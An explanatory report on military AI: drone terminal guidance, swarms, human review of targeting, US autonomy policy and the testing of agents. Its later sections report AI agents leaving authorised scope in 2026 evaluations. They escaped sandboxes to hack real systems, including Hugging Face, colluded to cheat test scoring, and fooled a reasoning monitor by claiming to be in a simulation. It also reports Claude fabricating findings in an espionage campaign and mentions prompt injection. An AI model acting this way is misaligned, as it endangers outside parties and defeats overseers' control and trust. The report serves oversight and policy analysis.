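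Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can block the signal when a drone descends. Even a working connection may lag by two or three seconds, which makes a fast vehicle hard to hit manually. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance.

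Ukraine had other ways to deal with jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes others that find their way through a jammed area by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. This method gets a drone to the right place but doesn't pick out a moving truck. Last-stage guidance had the advantage of being cheap and easy to learn. Training takes between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS, which helps because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Pilots therefore use the automatic dive most where jamming is heaviest, which is also where they are least able to call it off.

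### Hit rates and numbers

The most often quoted figure comes from CSIS, whose interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, not results from a controlled trial. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50 per cent of the time by hand, so guidance would roughly double their rate, while a beginner's might increase fivefold.

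Other figures have weaker support. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, cites The New York Times for a hit rate of more than 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones but doesn't identify who measured it. Brandon Tseng of the American company Shield AI was promoting its software when he claimed that ten drones in ten now hit their targets with it, compared with one in ten before, according to HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*.

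Technicians who work with AI-guided weapons, including a captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. A pilot in another brigade told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit had tested were "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. In NORDA's test, which avoided most such difficulties, a single car drove slowly in daylight with no trees or power lines in the way. These reports and CSIS's figures could both be right if guidance greatly helps an average pilot attack a target protected by jamming but adds little for an expert with a clear signal.

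The number of AI-enhanced drones in use has grown. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. But The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

AI guidance spread to longer-range drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). These drones, which include the Hornet, can fly 30 to 200 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites analysts' count of 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May. Ukraine's defence ministry counted about 181,000 verified drone strikes of all kinds that month and 257,000 in October, according to *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have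 struck* (UA.News, 2026). The two counts use different methods, and the ministry doesn't separate AI-guided from hand-flown attacks, so the share of strikes that AI completed in 2026 is unknown.

Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Russian Molniya and Lancet drones in the week to 4 November 2026 and claimed to have stopped about 91 per cent, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*. These figures also don't show how many of the drones could recognise a target.

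### Drones that divide targets among themselves

Weapons were dividing targets among themselves long before AI swarms were widely discussed. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile more than 20 years old. When several are fired in a salvo, the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

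Russia's V2U drones follow a similar order but can also react to one another. Their wings have different colours so each drone can recognise the one ahead of it in the queue. If a drone detects that the one ahead has missed, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the queue by mistake and cause the others to follow. People set the priorities before launch, but the drones decide in flight whether a target needs a second attack.

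CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukraine had not fielded a full drone swarm, meaning one that communicates, makes decisions and adapts as a group. The systems now in combat do less. Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets several drones fly to an area and circle there until the operator gives them targets. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when an operator found a target with one scout drone and two bomber drones attacked it automatically. The company has since tested groups of up to 25 drones.

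Swarmer (2026) reports that its technology has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but a mission may use its software without involving a swarm. The company's American chief executive, Alex Fink, said in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* that people still choose the targets because the technology can't be trusted to judge which ones are valid. In the same report, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre described swarms as being in testing, and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, called them "totally overhyped". Azhnyuk sells a rival approach, in which very large numbers of drones each operate autonomously rather than as a swarm.

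In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to find groups firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated, and so whether they coordinated or just flew at the same time.

A test in Maryland shows how easily the word "swarm" can mislead. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts that the journalist Katrina Manson watched an operator for the company Auterion mark five points on the image of a tank and press one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank, carrying chalk in place of explosives. The operator had given each drone its own point, so the test showed five drones using last-stage guidance at once, not a group dividing up targets among themselves.

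For its Swarm Forge project, the Pentagon wants groups of at least four drones from different makers that can find, track and strike a target with "minimal operator intervention", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). The drones would assign roles among themselves and have no single leader whose loss would disable the group. Officials also promised "meaningful human command", but did not explain how this fits with minimal intervention. In the project's solicitation, they admitted that the United States lacks both the stock of drones and the doctrine for massed attacks.

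Officials also wanted drones that adjust their confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission, a requirement that could matter more. A commander might release a group of drones to attack anything they identify as a launcher with 90 per cent confidence. If the software could lower that threshold to 70 per cent in flight, it would widen what the commander had authorised. The requirement could equally mean that an operator makes the adjustment, in which case a person would keep control of the attack.

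True swarming is largely unproven in combat, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. The Defense Department picked 25 companies from 133 submissions for a trial in Florida in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). An earlier demonstration there, in January, ended with a drone blowing up an inflatable tank. In a separate contest, the department is offering $100 million for swarms that obey voice commands. In November 2026 it was still announcing the development of software for one operator to control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

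### A cyber agent in a spying campaign

In the clearest public case of a state using a cyber agent, the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic noticed the suspicious use in mid-September 2025 and published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

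Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, a figure repeated in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. People chose which organisations to attack and stepped in at a few important decisions, so their 10 to 20 per cent of the work included the choices that mattered most. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented results, for example by claiming to have found secret information that was already public. The operators therefore had to check its findings, which limits how independent such an agent can be.

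Security researchers questioned whether the campaign was as autonomous or as new as Anthropic presented it. They mainly complained that Anthropic hadn't released the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders and test its account. Anthropic could see the group's conversations with Claude, so it was well placed to estimate how much the model did. But it linked the group to the Chinese state without publishing evidence that outsiders could check. It also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and itself as vigilant. The case is good evidence that a hacking group delegated long stretches of an operation to an AI agent, but weaker evidence that a state directed the operation.

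Anthropic ended the group's access by closing its accounts. A supplier could therefore stop an operation its customer wanted to continue, whereas a drone maker cannot stop a drone that has locked on to a target and lost its signal.

### Authority compared

The weapons in this table are listed roughly from least to most authority over what to attack. The cyber agent comes last because its actions aren't strikes.

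| System | What people decide beforehand | What the machine decides | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika drone group | The area and each target | The route to the area | The attack, until they order it |
| Single drone with last-stage guidance | The individual target | How to follow the target and steer into it | The dive, while the radio link works |
| Swarmer's scout and bombers | The target, which the operator finds with the scout | How the bombers carry out the attack | Not publicly established |
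| V2U group | The order of priority | Whether to take over a target that another drone missed | Not publicly established |
| Automatic defence of a ship or base | The directions covered, the definition of a threat and when automatic fire is on | Which object to shoot, and when | Further firing, if the crew reacts within seconds |
| Hornet, if it picks its own targets (unconfirmed) | The area and type of target | Which vehicle to hit | The attack, while the radio link works |
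| Harpy | The area, flight time and types of radar | Which radar to hit | Nothing after launch |
| Claude in the 2025 spying campaign | The organisations to attack and a few later steps | Most of the steps in between | The whole operation, by the group or by Anthropic |

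## Can a person keep control when the system works faster than people do?

A commander can control a fast system by having people review its proposals one at a time, or by setting limits beforehand and letting it act within them. The Defense Department says Maven relies on human review. Automatic ship defences rely mostly on preset limits. Review fails when the reviewer has no real chance of finding a mistake, and limits fail when they no longer fit the situation.

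### What a reviewer needs

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the moment of decision or through earlier authority over its design. For someone approving strikes, that comes down to four conditions:

- time to examine the proposal
- information that did not come through the system
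- an understanding of how the system works and where it tends to go wrong
- the power to refuse without penalty

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. An analyst who has an hour but only the software's own summary can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether it is true. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a target chosen by a neural network whose reasoning they can't follow. Reviewers probably can't be expected to follow every calculation, but they should at least know a model's typical errors, such as mistaking fuel trucks for missile launchers.

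Armed forces can teach reviewers about such errors only if someone records them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Defense Department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to represent the whole department.

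There is little public evidence about reviewers' power to refuse. The January strategy ties a system's funding partly to how much people use it, which gives project leaders a reason to dislike reviewers who often refuse. This incentive doesn't prove that anyone has punished a refusal.

Annett and Giordano argue that weakening human engagement, rather than autonomy itself, increases the danger. When software carries out tasks, for example, the officer overseeing it tends to become a passive observer. They propose auditable decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, but they report no trial of this scheme.

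### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

The official count of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days averages about 342 a day. If one person reviewed each target for ten minutes, the reviews would take 57 hours of work a day, or five people on twelve-hour shifts. At twenty seconds each, one person could review a day's targets in less than two hours.

A reviewer can read the software's label, glance at one image and see whether the coordinates match a list of protected sites in twenty seconds. With ten minutes, the reviewer can replay the drone video, check the date of the satellite image, open a report from another source and look for a school or clinic on a recent map. Learning who lives in a building can take a day of watching it.

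Human review can fail when the information is out of date. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school early in the war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. A reviewer with twenty seconds would probably see only the label. With ten minutes, the reviewer might notice that the data was old, but would still need a newer image to discover the school. It isn't known how long anyone spent reviewing that target.

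This example assumes that someone reviewed every target separately, which no official has confirmed. Officers may have approved dozens of points on one air base together, and planners may have studied other targets for months. The count also leaves out rejected proposals. If reviewers rejected half the targets they examined, they examined 26,000, which doubles the workload.

| Pace | Staff-hours a day at ten minutes each | Staff-hours a day at twenty seconds each |
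|---|---|---|
| 342 targets a day, the campaign average | 57 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 targets a day, the reported pace of the first 24 hours | 167 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 recommendations an hour all day, Maven's claimed capacity | 4,000 | 133 |

A large headquarters can spare 57 staff-hours, so the size of the campaign alone didn't force anyone to rush. At Maven's claimed maximum, though, ten-minute reviews would occupy 167 people around the clock. Extra staff also don't give reviewers more time when a launcher will drive away in five minutes. The roughly 4,000 targets that appeared after aircraft had taken off are therefore the most likely to have had a short review.

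### Why people accept wrong answers

Time helps only if reviewers use it to look for mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt, makes them less likely to do so.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, which the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A control group got no suggestion. The researchers also varied their description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested or trained.

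People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator trust AI too readily, which would be worse than no course at all. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

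*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which the imagined stakes were higher. The participants, who also weren't soldiers, saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then gave advice, and the participants could change their minds. They knew that the robot could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision more often than not, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

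Fewer studies have tested military participants. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, ran a survey experiment with senior officers at American war colleges in 2023 and found that they did not automatically trust AI-enabled weapons. Their trust depended partly on how forces would use and oversee the weapons. This is somewhat reassuring about officers' attitudes, but a survey can't show what they would do if a missile appeared to be heading for them.

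In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software produced about ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while military staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later round, the best software beat the human teams on both viability and speed. Neither round measured how often an officer reviewing ten good-looking plans would catch a bad one.

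### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on the Tornado. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

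According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the crew lacked almost everything they needed to check the software's classification. Equipment that would have connected the battery to the wider air-defence network had not arrived, so the crew had little information beyond their own radar. The aircraft's automatic identification signal wasn't working. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had written them to cover many types of missile. The crew's training had not prepared them for a misidentification. They could have refused to fire, but they might have been killed if the software had been right.

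The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. When Patriot fired on the Tornado, a person was in the loop with legal authority to refuse, but that authority made no difference because the crew saw nothing that contradicted the system.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute over hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described it in an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the software rated how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. By their account, after the army checked a sample and judged about 90 per cent of the identifications correct, officers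 spent around twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, while superiors pressed them for more targets.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. Both accounts of the review could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. But the accounts directly contradict each other on whether software identified the suspects, and neither side has published the logs that would settle this.

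If the officers' figures are right, reviewers could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 staff-hours, or five weeks' work for one person. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking that each person was male could not have removed most of those errors, because it would not catch men who were wrongly marked. The investigation didn't claim that Israel attacked everyone on the list.

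### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main American rule on this subject is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. American officials have argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon rather than steering it by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

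The directive works mainly through procedural requirements. Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must stop or request further input from the operator. Controls must be clear to trained operators and show how to switch functions off.

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. A substantial change to the algorithms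 or the intended targets can require a new review.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reason.

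The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any system that is "not a weapon system". Software that recommends targets but fires nothing appears to fall under that last exclusion, although the text doesn't mention it. Even if the department adopted the broader definition CSIS proposes and classed Maven as a weapon, Maven could still skip the senior review as a semi-autonomous system, because a person who clicks "approve" would count as having selected the target. The rules on testing and clear controls would then apply, but they would treat a person's twenty-second review of a target the same as a ten-minute one.

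Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, but acknowledges that it shows the Defense Department is serious about having a process. A department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", the claim Horowitz calls a myth.

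### The 2026 revision

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the revision to be completed by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. In July Just Security still described the revision as pending, and it isn't publicly established that the department has issued it since. The 2023 version is the latest public text for judging American practice.

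A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law defining the human role in decisions to use force.

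A Senate committee has approved a bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill follows a January order that, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, implied the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints on AI. It would extend the directive's standard to software that only plans or recommends, but neither the directive nor the bill defines that standard. The Senate had not passed the bill as of 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final version.

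### Limits set in advance

Defenders of autonomy object that this discussion holds machines to a standard people don't meet. Tired soldiers misread screens, shoot at friendly troops and stick to their first guess. Annett and Giordano accept that more autonomy can reduce some human errors and mental overload. Approving every action also takes a lot of labor. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single FPV drone strike, and argues that indefinite caution also carries risk while Russia gains experience.

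Commanders have always delegated. A general doesn't approve each artillery round, and a submarine captain may be out of contact for days. Commanders control subordinates through orders about where, when and against whom to use force. They can set similar limits for a machine in advance, when they have more time to think than a crew has in the last minute before impact.

This reply is sound when the limits keep civilians safe. If a ship's gun fires only over open sea, during an attack, and at objects approaching at missile speed, its crew need little judgment at each shot. Restricting the Harpy to radar signals works for a similar reason, although its operators can't recall the weapon if circumstances change.

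Control is weaker when the surroundings can change while the weapon is still operating within its limits. The loitering munition in the launcher example had two hours to search a square 10 km across. A convoy of buses travelling at 40 km/h could cross that square in 15 minutes, long after the commander had judged the road empty. A shorter time limit or a working link to the operator would reduce the danger. A human subordinate might notice the buses and hold fire, even if the order didn't cover them.

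Limits on target type also depend on the software identifying targets correctly. The Patriot crew had permission to shoot anti-radiation missiles, and the software classified the Tornado as one. A tighter limit on time or area would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Limits cannot constrain a weapon that is able to change them, as would happen if a Swarm Forge drone lowered its own confidence threshold in flight.

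An agent in a headquarters is harder to confine with geographic limits, because they don't stop it from overlooking a report. Commanders can still bar it from certain tools, require it to consult certain sources, and cap the number of targets it proposes. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can check 120 an hour. If the software sends them 1,000 an hour, they must either leave most of the proposals unread or stop checking them properly.

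## Can these systems be tested well enough to be given authority?

A commander who lets an agent act without asking first relies on a prediction of how it will behave in situations nobody has seen yet, and that prediction has to come mostly from tests. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current tests can justify in agents used for command and control. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They concluded that the documented methods can support narrow claims about such an agent, but not the general claim that it will behave acceptably in service.

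The study included no trials of its own. It drew on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may have better testing methods.

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system. It has three parts: the claims that must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence testers observed, and the argument for why test results support claims about the system in the field.

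A developer might claim that the agent watching a coast for threats to a convoy never moves a drone it has no permission to move, and offer as evidence 300 exercises in which it never did. The developer then has to show that the exercises resembled the war, with the same model, the same databases and a similar enemy. If the agent searched four databases in the exercises but searches nine in service, the test results are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

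According to Richard and colleagues, agents mainly weaken the argument that a system will behave in the field as it did in tests. A programme can complete every required test and still not justify that conclusion. The Defense Department's promise to test Agent Network rigorously is therefore hard to assess until the department publishes the claims it is testing.

### Four assumptions that agents weaken

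Testers can specify an agent's behaviour in advance, but they can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could reasonably put both in the class "reassign a unit" and try only the harmless one. Agents also choose what to read, so testers don't know all the inputs beforehand. An enemy can plant instructions in a document that an agent later retrieves, and checking the file's format won't reveal them.

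An agent's behaviour can change after it has been tested. Suppose an agent maintains the picture of nearby ships for a naval task group. At each change of watch, it passes on sensor reports and its own inferences without marking which is which. After a month, its memory holds many conclusions that were absent during testing, but no rule calls for a new test because nobody has changed the software. Its priorities may also shift, and an observer may be unable to tell whether it reordered its tasks because of new intelligence, as it should, or because it misread the commander's intent.

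**Testing each part separately does not show that the whole system will work.** Subagents that plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance may each pass their own tests, but the supply plan may assume that a brigade moves on Tuesday while the strike plan assumes Monday. The conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines the plans, and the staff officers who used to notice such conflicts in conversation are no longer part of the process. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker who combined two models obtained harmful output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The experiment shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, though it did not involve a military headquarters.

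An agent that continuously reassigns units is hard for a person to supervise, because it sets the number of decisions an officer must check, and the officer has least time when the fighting is heaviest. Automation bias makes the problem worse. Approval rates alone don't show whether officers are still checking, so Richard and colleagues want forces to record every rejection and the reason for it. They did not assess how to make effective supervision possible again, because that requires experiments with human operators. This is a large gap, since the department's assurances about Maven and Agent Network depend on human approval.

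### Claims that tests might still support

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible if the methods for testing them mature. The convoy agent shows what such claims could look like.

| Narrower claim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable for a bounded mission | It watches one coast road for launchers, under listed conditions | The enemy can change the conditions deliberately |
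| The steps are sound, as well as the answer | Reviewers check which reports it opened before it proposed a strike | Checking every step takes a great deal of labour |
| Software blocks forbidden actions | A separate program rejects any drone order outside the coastal zone | Nobody can reduce "protect the convoy" to an exact rule |
| Testers know how much the results vary | They repeat the same morning 100 times and count the different recommendations | A good average can hide severe failures in a few situations |

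Blocking forbidden actions looks like the most useful approach for delegated authority, because testers don't have to predict the agent's plans. They only have to show that the separate program catches every order outside the zone. But the program can't filter out unwise orders inside the zone.

Developers increasingly use other AI models as judges to check an agent's steps, which would save labour. But Richard and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI judges better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

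### What 30 steps and 300 trials can show

Suppose an agent's task has 30 steps, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

or about 74 per cent. To reach 99 per cent for the whole task, each step could fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. Real agents may do better, because they sometimes notice and correct an error. They may also do worse, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

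Testing the whole task avoids this calculation but leads to another. Suppose testers run 300 trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* for which 300 clean trials would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A perfect record is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rate would mean three or four failures a day at the pace of the Iran campaign, about 342 targets a day, if each target counted as one trial. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

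The trials must also be independent. If testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent did much the same thing each time a scenario was repeated, they would learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the limit would be close to 10 per cent. An agent that carries memories from one trial to the next creates a similar problem.

Even 300 independent trials measure only how often the agent fails in situations like those the testers chose, and in war the enemy chooses many of the situations. Suppose image-recognition software misses launchers under one kind of netting, which appears in one test image out of 500. An enemy who discovers this will put the netting on every launcher, and the failure rate could approach 100 per cent without any change to the software. Teams that play the enemy during testing can find some of these weaknesses, but they can't show how many remain.

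A model update weakens the limit because the trials tested the earlier model. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Yet in other tests, independent evaluators saw the same kind of failure when Astra attempted simulated attacks on outsiders. Every new model that the January strategy brings into service would therefore need fresh trials.

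### Agents that left their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

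For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Shivam (2026) in Business Standard. The reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they studied only one week of activity and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards.

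OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The tests were meant to run without an internet connection, as their instructions stated, but a configuration mistake had left one open. In the most serious case for outsiders, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In August Anthropic found another incident, dating from January.

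Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later concluded that the models had tended to misread or disregard evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. A short test would probably have missed it too. A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had a little over a 1 per cent chance of including any of the six.

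The rate was much higher in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 10 of 122 cyber test runs in late July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could use the open internet for. OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible cause.

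METR has documented 44 cases of leading companies' agents defying what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

These figures don't measure how often military agents would fail. The developers and the institute told the models to hack something and switched off or reduced the usual safeguards. An agent that compares sailing times for a convoy has a different task and fewer tools. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned task. The closest military equivalent is a cyber agent, which would also be told to break into a system and could hit a hospital's network while looking for a way into an army's.

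The developers had full access to their own models and still did not foresee these incidents, so an armed force shouldn't treat a supplier's pre-release tests as enough. Anthropic's models also reached the internet after being told in their instructions that there was no connection. A commander who wants an agent to stay inside a zone therefore needs software or network controls, because an instruction may not keep it there.

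An agent's explanations are weak evidence as well. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim. An officer who reads an agent's account of why a target is valid could make the same mistake.

### Legal review of new weapons

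Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Each state organises its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

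Lawyers can answer most of these questions about a new rifle from its design. For a munition that selects its own targets, they also need to know how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher, and in what weather and terrain, so the review can be only as good as the tests that measure this. It is less clear whether the article covers decision-support systems. One state might regard targeting software as a means or method of warfare because it shapes attacks, while another might treat it as ordinary office software.

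Software updates can make the review out of date. Suppose lawyers approve a loitering munition in March, and in April the supplier delivers new recognition software that finds more launchers under trees but also marks more civilian lorries. The warhead is the same, but the munition no longer behaves as it did when the lawyers approved it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review modified weapons again, and Directive 3000.09 can require a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms. But someone has to recognise that a change is substantial, and a supplier may not know how an update will affect the software's handling of targets it has never been tested on.

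A force could refuse all updates, but it would lose corrections, and an agent's memory would keep changing anyway. As an alternative, Richard and colleagues point to the US regulator of medical devices, which can approve a defined range of changes in advance. For a munition, updates that pass a fixed set of tests and add no new target types could go straight into service, and all others would return to the lawyers. CSIS proposes that suppliers provide a sheet listing what each agent can do. Lawyers could compare the sheets from before and after an update, although the sheets would not show a change in error rates.

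### The case for fielding early

Supporters of fast fielding reply that testing before deployment will never settle these questions, so forces should field systems early, monitor them continuously and correct them. The defence secretary took the same view in his January strategy.

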